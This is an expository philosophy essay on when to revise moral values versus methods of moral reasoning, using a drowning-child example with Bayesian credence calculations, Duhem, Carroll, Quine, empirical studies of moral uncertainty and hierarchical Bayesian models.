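# When to revise moral values and when to revise methods of moral reasoning

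## Moral values, methods of moral reasoning, and doubt about each

Moral revision is a change in what a person or society believes about right and wrong, or in how they form those beliefs. Philosophers study it in several fields. Work on moral uncertainty is about what to do and believe when it is unclear which moral claims are true. Moral epistemology is the study of what justifies moral beliefs, and a newer literature on moral revolutions covers how societies came to condemn practices they had long accepted, such as slavery. In all of these fields, it matters whether a person is wrong about what is important or is reasoning badly about it. These mistakes need different corrections, and a person who has made one of them may find it hard to tell which.

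### Ana and the two children

Ana passes a shallow pond on her way home and sees a child drowning in it. Nobody else is around. She immediately judges that she must wade in, although it will ruin a good pair of shoes. At home she finds a letter from a charity that could save the life of a child in another country for the price of the shoes. She thinks giving would be generous, but that it wouldn't be wrong to keep the money. Then her two judgments start to bother her, because each child will die without help and the help costs the same. She notices one difference, that the first child is near and the second far away, and wonders whether distance matters morally.

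Peter Singer (1972) made the drowning child famous in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written while millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. Muddy clothes are not morally significant, so we must save the child in the pond. The principle takes no account of distance, so it applies equally to a stranger ten thousand miles away. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) wrote that he knew of nobody who had disputed the claim that distance in itself makes no moral difference. Frances Kamm does dispute it. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she argues that what is close "looms larger" from a human being's point of view, that morality allows us to act from that point of view, and that those who do so acquire strong duties to the people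 near them.

So Ana's question is open, and if she has made a mistake it could lie in a fact, a value or a method.

She may be wrong about a fact. If her money would never reach the distant child, she has no duty to send it, the two cases were never alike, and the puzzle goes away without any change in her morals. Or she may have been assuming that the money would go astray when it would in fact arrive. Singer allows that we may be better placed to judge what a nearby person needs, and that this would be a reason to help those near us first. He thinks this reason has lost most of its force, because relief organisations can post expert observers where the famine is. In these cases, distance matters only because it affects the chance of helping. Kamm (2012), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, gives the standard form of the remaining question, which is whether the duty to aid near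 strangers is stronger just because they are near, all other things being equal.

That question concerns an object-level moral value, which is a claim about what is good, bad, right or wrong. "Distance does not lessen a duty to help" is one such claim, and its denial is another. If distance does lessen the duty, Ana's two verdicts may both have been right, and her worry was needless. If it does not, and nothing else separates the cases, she must pay.

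The fault may also lie in Ana's method of moral reasoning. A method of moral reasoning is a way of getting from considerations to moral conclusions, including a view of what counts as evidence and how much weight it deserves. Ana's method is to look at one case at a time and trust her reaction to it. Each reaction gives her a moral judgement, a verdict on a particular case, which she then uses as evidence for or against general moral claims. Here she compares two judgements, notices that one child is far away, and infers that distance explains the difference. But the cases differ in other ways too. At the pond she was the only possible rescuer, while the charity presumably wrote to thousands of people. Singer argues that the number of other possible helpers does not lessen an obligation either. Even if he is right, Ana may have been reacting to that number, in which case her reaction tells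 her little about distance.

Travis Timmerman raises a well-known objection to Singer of this methodological kind. He argues that the nearly universal judgement about the drowning child does not justify the general principle that Singer's argument needs. Someone could accept this objection and still believe that we must save the child, or even believe the principle on other grounds.

Experiments also give reason not to trust reactions to cases too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) reports that people asked to defend their moral intuitions often find nothing to say, and that their responses to hypothetical cases change with the order in which they see the cases. Professional philosophers show such lapses too. This is a reason for caution with Ana's method, but far from a reason to ignore every judgement about a case, because an order effect shows that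 something irrelevant has influenced a verdict without showing which order produced the better one.

A person's confidence in a method of moral reasoning can differ from their confidence in particular moral values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we may have firm convictions about how to approach a class of moral problems while being unsure of the answers. For example, Ana might be sure that she ought to compare cases that differ only in distance, but have no idea what she will conclude.

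We can naturally describe the question of method as higher than the question of value. There is more than one way to order questions, but here one question is higher than another if its answer governs how one should go about answering the other. For example, "Should I trust my reactions to single cases?" is a higher question than "Does distance matter?"

### Moral and factual uncertainty

The first of Ana's possible errors differs in kind from the other two. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty that stems from moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones. Its opening example is close to Ana's. Alice has £20, which would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money could do, but she does not know whether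 it is permissible to buy the meal because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty slightly more narrowly, as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles. Suppose Ana is certain that distance is irrelevant but unsure whether the charity is honest. She is then unsure what she ought to do, but on this definition her uncertainty is factual rather than moral, because an audit of the charity could settle it.

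MacAskill and his co-authors think people can't always tell which kind of doubt they have, as Luca Zanetti recounts in an article for the London School of Economics. A diner hesitating over a lobster may not know whether the doubt is about the moral importance of animal suffering or about the physiology of lobsters. Zanetti replies that a person torn between conflicting moral theories must know what those theories prescribe, and so should be able to work out how much of the uncertainty is moral. That seems right for someone choosing between worked-out theories. But Ana has two verdicts and a suspicion rather than a theory, and she could easily mistake a doubt about charities for a belief about distance.

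Doubt about method fits less neatly into this scheme. MacAskill and colleagues offer a metanormative theory, a theory of how to choose when unsure which moral theory is true, and they explicitly set aside uncertainty about which theory of epistemology is correct. Their book does discuss faulty reasoning, but as a reason to be less confident in one's favoured moral view. They argue that ethics requires us to weigh simplicity and elegance against intuitive plausibility, and that a mistake about even one such consideration could radically change a person's view. Upbringing, self-interest and the opinions of peers can also bias the result. Being less confident leaves open what to do about the reasoning itself, and a person who only lowers her confidence will keep making the same mistake.

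### Credence and conditionalisation

Philosophers measure confidence with credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Ana can have credences about moral claims without having a complete moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues allow credences in single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. They do not require these credences to be precise.

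Some people find it odd to assign a probability to a moral claim. If utilitarianism is true, it is presumably true necessarily, so it is unclear what a 35 per cent chance of it would mean. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, grants that the easiest answer is to treat such numbers as levels of confidence, since people do suspect that a moral theory is true without being sure. He finds this answer incomplete, because a Nazi's great confidence in his moral outlook does not excuse what he did. Whether that confidence was well grounded seems more relevant. Similarly, Ana's credence that distance matters may describe her state of mind perfectly and still be one she ought not to have.

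The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalisation: on learning some evidence, a person's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in that claim conditional on the evidence. For a claim H and evidence E, with Cr for credence,

new Cr(H) = old Cr(H given E) = old Cr(E given H) × old Cr(H) ÷ old Cr(E).

Suppose Ana begins with a credence of 0.5 that distance lessens the duty to help. She then imagines two cases that differ only in distance, and still feels free to keep the money in the far case. Before the exercise, she gave this reaction a probability of 0.8 if distance matters and 0.4 if it does not, so its overall probability was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Her new credence that distance matters is therefore (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67.

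If she had instead thought the reaction 80 per cent likely whether or not distance matters, because faraway people are less vivid to everybody, her credence that distance matters would have stayed at 0.5. Her starting credence, her experience and the rule she follows are the same in both cases, so the different result comes entirely from how far she trusts her reactions to reflect moral truth, which is a question of method. Conditionalisation determines how she should update once she has put numbers on that trust, but not what the numbers should be.

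Moral claims can also bear on one another in this way. Sepielli gives the example of pushing a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. One supposed reason against pushing is the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm we intend as harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. If the doctrine is false, the claim that one ought to push becomes more probable but not certain, because there may be some other reason against pushing.

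### Why a conflict does not show what to give up

Suppose Ana accepts Singer's principle and believes that the charity would save the child at no significant cost to her. It follows that she must pay, but she judges that she need not. At least one of these three beliefs is false, and she cannot tell which by logic alone.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, described the same predicament in physics early in the twentieth century. One of his examples is Otto Wiener's test of Franz Neumann's claim that the vibration in polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two interfering beams would produce a certain pattern of light and dark bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's prediction also relied on the assumptions that the mean kinetic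 energy of the vibration measures the intensity of light and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by giving up the assumption about kinetic energy. Duhem's general thesis is that a physicist can test only a whole group of hypotheses, and that a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, distinguishes this thesis from W. V. Quine's.

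Ana's beliefs form a group of this kind. Her trust in her own reactions plays the role that the photographic plate played for Wiener, because it entitles her to treat the verdict "I may keep the money" as a finding. She can restore consistency by deciding that the money would not help after all, adding a clause about distance to the principle, or dropping the principle. She can also reject the verdict, as Singer does. He writes that how people ordinarily judge has nothing to do with the validity of his conclusion, which stands unless someone rejects the principle or finds a flaw in the argument. His position is not illogical, and neither is the nearly opposite position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning, that a moral theory can be overturned when its implications for concrete cases trouble us on reflection.

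However, if Ana rejects the verdict because she thinks reactions to single cases are unreliable, she needs some reason to keep trusting her conviction that she must save the child in the pond, which is also a reaction to a single case. If she gives up both, she loses whatever support the pond case gave the principle. This problem affects Singer less, because he asks readers to accept the principle directly and presents the pond as an application of it. But finding a general principle obvious is also a reaction, and somebody could ask why it deserves more trust.

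Duhem compared the physicist with a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, while a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel. He thought physicists choose which hypothesis to revise by "good sense", which is vaguer than logic and does not persuade everyone at the same time. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding one correction after another, and gave it up after Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Logic would have let Biot continue, but Duhem thought that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense.

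Duhem made these claims about physics, not ethics. He thought the logic of testing was much simpler in sciences like physiology, except where they borrow the physicist's instruments. Applying his claims to Ana is an analogy, and it is weakest when it comes to checking one's instruments. A physicist who distrusts a photographic plate can test it on a light of known brightness, but Ana has no known moral truths on which to test her reactions. MacAskill and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they discuss overconfidence. In psychological studies, people who called themselves 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can run the same test directly on fundamental moral beliefs, because there is no independent record of which ones were correct. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should still expect overconfidence in ethics because it is so common elsewhere.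 That is reasonable, but it doesn't help Ana decide which of her beliefs to be less confident about.

### Four questions

Ana's difficulty raises four questions. One is whether a single model can hold her doubt about distance together with her doubt about her reactions, so that one piece of evidence can change both, or whether the second doubt has to stay outside any model that she uses to handle the first. Another is how the two kinds of change differ. Going from a credence of 0.5 to 0.67 about distance looks like ordinary learning, while ceasing to count reactions as evidence changes what learning would be, and it is not obvious what could justify that step except some further method. (One candidate is reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements, principles and background theories until they support one another.)

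The third question concerns whole societies. Singer said that his argument required a change in "our moral conceptual scheme", including where we draw the line between duty and charity. That sounds more like replacing one scientific paradigm with another than like correcting a single belief, though the comparison may not hold up. The last question is practical. Ana faces a conflict and has a letter to answer, and she needs a way to decide whether to look into the charity, change her mind about distance, or stop trusting the reactions that created the conflict.

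## How changing a belief about values differs from changing a way of reasoning

Ana can settle her conflict by changing her mind about distance, or by ceasing to trust the reactions that made her feel free to keep the money. Calling the loss of trust a higher-level change is natural but ambiguous, because philosophers use "level" for at least three different orderings, and a claim that is high in one may be low in another.

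### Generality, order and grain

Claims about values can be ordered by generality. "Ana must save this child" is a verdict on a single case. "Anyone who can easily save a drowning child must do so" is a rule, and utilitarianism is a theory that covers every choice anyone could make. A theory covers more cases than a verdict, but it need not include any guidance about how to reason.

Norms can also be ranked by order, in the logician's sense of first-order and higher-order claims. A norm about how to apply or assess other norms is of a higher order than those norms, so "do not trust verdicts on single cases" is of a higher order than "distance does not lessen a duty to help". Sepielli means this ordering when he discusses higher-level normative uncertainty, which goes beyond uncertainty about what one ought to do. A higher-order norm can be very specific. Suppose Ana read the charity's letter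 just after quarrelling with a fundraiser, and decides to ignore the verdict she reached that evening. Her norm is of a higher order than utilitarianism, even though it concerns only one verdict on one case.

The remaining ordering is by grain, meaning how many distinctions a description draws. List and Valentini, in *What normative facts should political theory be about?*, take this ordering from the sciences. The molecules in a tank of water at 80 degrees Celsius can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways, and someone explaining a steam engine does not need to know which arrangement they are in. Temperature belongs to a higher level because it leaves out this detail. List and Valentini think that political norms relate to moral ones in the same way. Utilitarians, Kantians and Aristotelians may all agree that citizens should make collective decisions democratically and respect certain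 basic rights, although they disagree about why. List and Valentini hold that, at the political level, there is a fact about which rights citizens should have, but no fact about which of these moral doctrines is true.

This is a claim about indeterminacy, not uncertainty. If a patient asks a doctor whether to pray for salvation, the doctor will presumably answer that this is not a medical question. A doctor who thought there was an unknown medical fact about it would have to treat it as a decision under uncertainty, and might recommend prayer as a bet that takes little effort. List and Valentini also contrast their view with the rules of evidence in a courtroom, where a judge who excludes a forced confession still assumes that there is a fact about who committed the crime.

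Suppose Ana also sits on a public committee that divides up an aid budget, and that reasonable people in her society disagree about distance. On List and Valentini's view, while on the committee she should treat the question as having no answer and look for principles that all the reasonable views support. At home she can keep wondering about it. Her credences are the same in both places, but what counts as evidence differs. List and Valentini allow that a person's own contested judgements may be evidence in personal morality, but think political theory should use only evidence that people can establish publicly. So Ana's method may change when she moves to a coarser level, even though she has found no fault in it.

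People can also avoid a question of method by reasoning in less detail. List and Valentini imagine a politics department, divided between analytic theorists and postmodernists, that must hire a colleague. If each side argues from its own idea of good scholarship, the meeting turns nasty. They do better to rely on standards they share, such as publication in generally recognised journals, and leave open which approach to scholarship is right.

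Some critics see this as moral double bookkeeping. A liberal Catholic, for example, would have to believe that there is a moral fact about whether abortion kills a person and that there is no such fact at the political level. List and Valentini reply that a judge can coherently say that the law is silent about moral personhood. But a critic could accept that answer as part of the judge's job and still think that the moral fact bears on what the law should be. List and Valentini also require a reasonable view to be compatible with basic liberal principles, which is itself a moral requirement, and they acknowledge that people who do not share their liberal aims may prefer a different account. However, one can reject their view of politics and still accept that norms differ in grain.

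Grain also differs from generality. Utilitarianism is about as general as a moral claim can be, but it is fine-grained because it answers questions on which List and Valentini's political theorist takes no side. "This prisoner must have a fair trial" is about one person, but it can belong to the coarse political level because many competing doctrines support it. Neither claim is about how to reason. Values and methods differ in order, so we can't tell which of the two a claim is from how general or coarse it is.

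### Why a rule of inference is not another premise

Someone might think that using a method just consists in having one more belief, namely the belief that the method is a good one. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, gives a reason to doubt this. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

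(B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise replies that it does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept this too, and writes it in his notebook as C. The Tortoise agrees, but points out that a reader could accept A, B and C without accepting Z, unless they also accepted that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still has not accepted Z.

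Achilles keeps adding true sentences, when what he needs is for the Tortoise to make an inference. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual moral, which is that we must grant modus ponens as a rule of inference before we can reach any conclusion. (Modus ponens is the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".)

Similarly, Ana could sincerely believe that her reactions to single cases are good evidence, but this belief would not change her view of distance until she let a reaction change her credence. She could even work out that her credence ought to be 0.67 and keep thinking and acting as if it were 0.5. Having a method depends partly on what a person does with her beliefs, so she can adopt or lose one without noticing. For example, a person who says she distrusts gut reactions may still rely on them every day.

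Carroll's regress shows that not every rule can be a premise, but it does not show that any particular rule is beyond question. Ana can state her trust in her reactions as a claim, doubt it, and look for evidence about it, as long as she reasons in some other way while she does.

Rules of inference also do not determine which beliefs to give up. Harman (1984) argues that people wrongly identify reasoning with proof. A proof shows that some statements follow from others. Reasoning, for Harman, is a procedure for revising one's beliefs, and it often leads people to abandon beliefs as well as acquire them. *Change in View* (1986) describes Mary, who believes that she will see a box of Cheerios if she looks in the cupboard. She looks and sees no Cheerios. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, so by the standard rules of logic they imply every statement. Mary drops her belief about what she would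 see in the cupboard rather than start believing every statement.

Logic likewise allows Ana either to conclude that she must pay or to give up Singer's principle. She can work out what the principle implies without accepting it, so reasoning does not always involve revising beliefs. But to decide what to believe, she needs to know more than what the principle implies.

*Logic, Reasoning and Revision* (2016) responds to Harman by trying to restore the link between logic and norms for belief, using a formal model based on logics of knowledge and belief. But even if there is a norm against inconsistent beliefs, Ana could comply with it by dropping any one of her conflicting beliefs. In *Change in View*, Harman advises making small changes that leave one's beliefs more coherent. This usually favours changing one belief over changing a method, because a method supports many beliefs. Ana uses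 her reactions to judge friends, colleagues and politicians, so if she stopped trusting all those reactions, she would have to reconsider much more than one letter.

### Four ways for Ana to change

Suppose Ana decides to pay. Someone who sees only the payment can't tell what has changed in her. She may have revised a belief because of new evidence, changed her view of what counts as evidence, thought of a new moral view, or come to care about something else.

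In the simplest case, updating, Ana changes her credence that distance matters but not how she interprets her reactions. She had given a probability of 0.8 to feeling free to keep the money if distance matters, and 0.4 if it does not. Suppose she instead feels obliged to help the distant child as well. The probability of that was 0.2 if distance matters and 0.6 if it does not, so her credence that distance matters falls from 0.5 to (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.25.

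In the next case, Ana does feel free to keep the money, and her credence that distance matters rises to 0.67. She then stops treating the reaction as evidence, and her credence returns to 0.5. It falls because she has changed one of the numbers that determined how the reaction affected her, not because she has learned a new argument about distance or had a new reaction to a case. This change will also affect what she learns from the next reaction of the same kind.

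Ana may also come across a moral view that had never occurred to her. Philosophers call this awareness growth. She has been dividing her credence between the claim that distance lessens the duty to help and the claim that it does not. A friend then suggests that we owe more to people we encounter in person, and that distance itself is irrelevant. Ana had no earlier credence in this view, not even a credence of zero, so she cannot apply conditionalisation, which starts from an old credence.

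In *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) propose that when people become aware of new possibilities, the relative probabilities of the possibilities they had already considered should stay the same. The friend's view is one way for distance in itself not to matter, so it only divides up a claim that Ana had already considered. By their rule, her credence that distance matters should therefore stay at 0.67.

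Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this is not a general requirement of rationality. Ana's case seems to support them. When she imagined the distant child, she probably imagined somebody she would never meet, so the friend's view predicts her reaction just as well as the view that distance matters. Suppose she goes back to her starting credences and splits the 0.5 against distance equally, with 0.25 for the friend's view and 0.25 for the view that neither distance nor personal encounter matters. She gives her reaction a probability of 0.8 on the friend's view and keeps 0.4 for the other. Her credence that distance matters is then

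(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57.

It has fallen from 0.67 because she has noticed a rival explanation of evidence she already had. Karni and Vierø's rule still looks right when a new possibility is irrelevant to the old evidence.

Finally, Ana may change what she cares about. Suppose she spends a month in the country where the charity works and makes friends there. The death of a child in that country now upsets her as much as a death in her own street, and she pays. She may always have thought she ought to pay but not cared enough to do it, or she may still think she is free to keep the money but no longer want to. One way to tell this from a change of belief is to ask her about her earlier self. If she has changed her mind about distance, she should say she used to be wrong. If she has only come to care more, she can say she used to care less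 without saying she was mistaken about what is right. Philosophers who think moral judgements are themselves desires or similar attitudes will make this distinction differently.

These changes can also occur together. During her month abroad, Ana may learn something new about the charity, come to distrust her old reactions and encounter moral views that are new to her. Afterwards, she may not be able to tell which of these led her to pay.

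### Whether a change of method is always a change of belief

Updating seems different from the other changes because it alone follows the formula for conditionalisation. A defender of the formula can reply that Ana's model was too small. She could add the claim that her reactions reflect moral truth and assign it a credence. When she reads that people's verdicts vary with the order in which they see the cases, she lowers this credence by conditionalisation, which gives her reactions less weight. (Statisticians often use models with several layers of hypotheses in this way.) On this proposal, every change of method is a change of belief in a larger model.

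The proposal rightly treats Ana's loss of trust as a response to evidence and allows the loss to be partial. It also explains why a psychological finding about the order of cases can affect what she should think about distance, even though the finding has nothing to do with distance.

However, it is too easy to find a larger model. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, showed that with a finite number of possibilities, any change in credences can be reproduced by conditionalisation in an enlarged model, unless it gives a positive credence to something that previously had a credence of zero. For example, Ana's credence that distance matters falls from two-thirds to one-half when she stops trusting her reaction. To reproduce this, we add a claim F and suppose that Ana gave F a probability of 1/2 if distance matters and 1 if it does not. Before she learns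 F, her credence that F is true and distance matters is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and her credence that F is true and distance does not matter is 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. These are equal, so when she learns F, her credence that distance matters becomes one-half.

The calculation works whether or not F is a good reason. If a blow to the head had changed Ana's credence in the same way, we could let F be the claim that she had received the blow. So the existence of a larger model does not show that Ana learned anything. It would show this if she had those conditional credences beforehand, for instance if she already thought that order effects would be a reason to trust her reactions less. Some people do think this in advance, but for those who have never considered the question, the larger model describes a way of thinking that they acquired only when they changed.

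The larger model also leaves some things fixed. One is the list of possibilities, which changes when someone thinks of a new moral view. Another is what Ana enters as evidence. It makes a great difference whether she enters "I felt free to keep the money," which is a report about her, or "I may keep the money," which is a moral claim.

The rule for updating also stays fixed. If Ana starts to doubt conditionalisation, she can add "conditionalisation is the right rule" to her model and give it a credence. But she would change this credence by conditionalising. Even if it fell almost to zero, the model would still update by conditionalisation, because a claim inside the model does not change the model's rule for updating. Achilles had the same difficulty with his notebook.

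So the redescription works well for methods that give a certain weight to some kind of evidence. That covers much of what Ana is unsure about, including how much to trust her reactions. It works badly for the rule she uses to update her beliefs. She can always build a larger model that treats that rule as one hypothesis among others, but she will need some rule to update her beliefs in that model too.

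### Whether a question has a fixed level

The content of a claim determines how general it is, so "Everyone must help when helping is easy" will always cover more cases than "Ana must help". Whether one question is of a higher order than another is less stable. "Should I trust my reactions?" seems to be of a higher order than "Does distance matter?" But suppose Ana reads Singer and becomes certain that distance does not matter. Her feeling that she owes less to a distant child is then evidence that her reactions are unreliable, and she is using a claim about values to test a method of reasoning.

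Philosophers disagreed about a similar question in the mid-twentieth century. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Rudolf Carnap (1950) distinguished questions asked inside a linguistic framework from questions about the framework itself. Once we have rules for talking about numbers, for example, we can use them to prove that there is a prime number greater than a hundred. Carnap thought that asking whether numbers exist apart from any such rules makes sense only as a question about whether to adopt this way of talking. He considered that a practical decision, which can be judged by how simple and fruitful the framework is but is not true or false.

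Carnap was not writing about ethics, but his distinction could be extended to Ana. If she accepts that verdicts on cases count as evidence, "Does distance matter?" would be an internal question. "Should verdicts on cases count as evidence?" would be an external question, which she would answer by adopting a policy rather than by discovering a fact. This account fits some disagreements about method, such as how much weight to give to simplicity in a moral theory, but it fits Ana's doubt less well. She wants to know whether her reactions are likely to mislead her, and an order effect seems to be evidence that they are, as well as a practical reason to use another method.

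Quine rejected Carnap's sharp division. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one by one, as Duhem had said of hypotheses in physics. In his view, we can keep any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs, and no statement is immune to revision, including the laws of logic. Statements differ only in how much else we would have to change to give them up. On this view, Ana's trust in her reactions is a belief like her belief about distance, but more of her other beliefs depend on it.

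Quine's picture explains why people revise their methods less often than their opinions, and how one finding can bear on both. But it runs into Carroll's problem. If Ana gives up one belief, she has to give up or adjust others that depended on it, and she needs a rule to work out which. If that rule is only another belief in the system, she needs a further rule to work out how it bears on the rest, and so on. Quine may be right that she could revise any rule, but at any one time she must use some rules that she is not revising.

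Wittgenstein allows for both of these points in *On Certainty*. He compares our picture of the world to a river. Some propositions have hardened and act as a channel for others that remain fluid, but over time either kind can turn into the other. He distinguishes the movement of the water from a shift of the river-bed, although he says there is no sharp boundary between them. We may test a proposition by experience at one time and use it as a rule of testing at another.

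People once had to defend the claim that slavery is wrong by appealing to principles their opponents already accepted. Today, most philosophers would consider a moral theory refuted if it implied that slavery was permissible. The claim is just as general as before, but it has changed from a conclusion that needed support to a test of other claims.

Whether a question is first-order or higher-order therefore depends on what someone takes for granted in a particular inquiry, and two people who disagree about Ana's case may simply be taking different things for granted. Singer starts from a principle and asks whether our reactions to cases deserve any weight, while a critic tests the principle against those reactions. Wittgenstein's comparison describes how a claim can move between being assumed and being tested, but it gives no criterion for when it should. The comparison also applies more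 naturally to propositions than to inference itself, because Ana can stop using "my reactions are reliable" as a test and start testing it, but she has to keep making inferences while she does so.

### Experiments on doubt about facts and doubt about values

Philosophers can distinguish kinds of moral doubt that other people do not experience as different. Maximilian Theisen and Markus Germar ran two studies in Germany to test whether uncertainty about the facts of a case is psychologically distinct from what they call normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about how to evaluate those facts. Theisen reports the studies in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), and he and Germar also published them as an article, *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?* (2024).

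They first wrote statements such as "I lack important information to be able to judge the action" and "Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action". Nine philosophers who had published on the subject rated how well the statements captured the intended kind of doubt. Then 265 participants each described a situation in which they were unsure what was morally right, and rated how far each statement applied to it. Because everyone described a different situation, the results did not depend on one artificial dilemma.

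Theisen and Germar used factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They found three reliable groups, which they labelled lack of information, unclear consequences and normative uncertainty. The two groups about facts correlated with each other at 0.64, and less strongly with normative uncertainty, at 0.47 and 0.44. So people who were unsure of the facts also tended to be unsure of their values, but the two kinds of uncertainty were far from identical.

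In the second study, 402 participants each judged eight scenarios, four about a company that had to respond to public criticism and four about an oil ship in distress. In one company scenario, participants chose between two climate policies, one known to work better than the other. In another, the effectiveness of one policy was in doubt. A third set a climate policy against a workplace safety policy, so participants had to choose between two values. The fourth combined the doubtful effectiveness with the conflict of values.

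The same three groups of statements appeared again, but Theisen reports a much higher correlation of 0.78 between uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values. Some of this came from how uncertain people felt overall, and controlling for that reduced the correlation to 0.49.

Changing the scenarios also had mixed effects. The table below shows how much each uncertainty score changed when the researchers added one difficulty to a scenario that did not contain the other. They calculated the scores from ratings on a six-point scale.

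| Change to the scenario | Uncertainty about facts | Uncertainty about values |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful facts | +1.32 | +1.35 |
| Conflict of values | +0.84 | +1.57 |
| Doubtful facts, controlling for overall certainty | +0.33 | +0.24 |
| Conflict of values, controlling for overall certainty | no clear effect | +0.56 |

Theisen and Germar conclude that the philosophical distinction is psychologically real. The evidence is good for conflicts of values, which specifically increased uncertainty about values after controlling for overall certainty. It is weaker for doubtful facts, which affected both scores by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that the scores partly measure the strength of a person's uncertainty as well as its kind. They also cite Ittay Nissan-Rozen's argument that people who can't resolve a doubt about the facts face a further moral question about how to act without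 knowing them. If participants were thinking about that question, doubtful facts should have made them less sure of their values.

The studies do not test the distinction between values and methods. Some statements in the normative uncertainty group describe a conflict about values, such as having moral views that lead to different evaluations. Others are closer to doubts about method, such as not knowing which argument should be decisive or how to apply one's moral concepts. Participants tended to answer all of these alike. People may not separate the two kinds of doubt, or the two may just usually occur together in the situations participants described, most of which involved conflicting values. The researchers also found a group of statements about which aspects of a situation are morally relevant, but they dropped it because its reliability was 0.696, below their cut-off of 0.7. Ana has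 begun to doubt her own reactions to the case, but none of the original 41 statements was about whether participants trusted theirs.

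## Learning about values and about one's own reliability together

A model that includes both Ana's doubt about whether distance matters and her doubt about whether her reactions are reliable must allow a single reaction to change her credences about both. Statisticians handle such problems with layered models called hierarchical Bayesian models. Each higher hypothesis sets the probabilities of the hypotheses below it, and the lowest ones set the probabilities of what the learner will observe. Conditionalising on an observation changes the credences in all the layers at once.

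In these models, a hypothesis is "higher" than another if it sets the other's probability. The higher hypothesis is usually also more general, but it need not be higher-order, since it may have nothing to do with reasoning.

### Learning what bags are like

The philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that the rest of that bag is black too. One marble would normally be poor evidence about a whole bag, but she has learned that bags in this stack are uniform in colour. Goodman called this kind of belief about bags in general, which shapes her hypotheses about each particular bag, an overhypothesis.

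Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could acquire an overhypothesis. The bottom layer of their model contains hypotheses about the mix of colours in each bag of marbles in a stack. The next layer contains hypotheses about how uniform bags tend to be and what the average mix is across the stack. They fix the top layer, a weak expectation about uniformity and averages, in advance. After ten all-white bags, ten all-black bags and one black marble from a new bag, the model estimates the proportion of black marbles in the new bag at 0.99. A simpler model that cannot learn about bags in general gives 0.75, whatever the earlier bags contained.

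Children seem to learn in a similar way. Kemp and his co-authors test their model against an experiment in which researchers taught 17-month-olds names for four made-up kinds of object, with two examples of each. The two examples had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the researchers showed the children an object of a new kind and asked which of three others belonged with it. The children picked the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a replication, although even 19-month-olds do not normally favour shape in this test. The model also favours shape after the same training. But children who saw the objects without hearing names for them did not extend the lesson to new kinds, whereas the model implies that they should have, as long as they understood which objects belonged together.

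A learner can also become surer of the general claim than of any particular one. Kemp and colleagues gave their model two marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs were mixed, five were white and five were black. Two marbles are weak evidence about a bag, so the model remained uncertain about each bag but became fairly certain about what bags in the stack were like. Similarly, Ana might have good evidence that many of her moral reactions are wrong without being able to point to one that is.

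### Testing a general theory through specific ones

Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, apply these models to science. In one example, a scientist wants to draw a curve through some data points. Specific curves are at the bottom level, and families of curves, such as straight lines and quadratics, are above them. The choice between building curves from powers of x and building them from waves is above those. The scientist cannot compare a family with the data directly, so a family gains credence when the curves it makes probable fit the data well.

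Carnap thought that changing a framework was a practical decision, unlike changing a belief within it. In a hierarchical model, both changes depend on evidence and follow the same rule, although evidence bears on the framework less directly. Henderson and colleagues summarize this as "Many levels, one dynamical principle".

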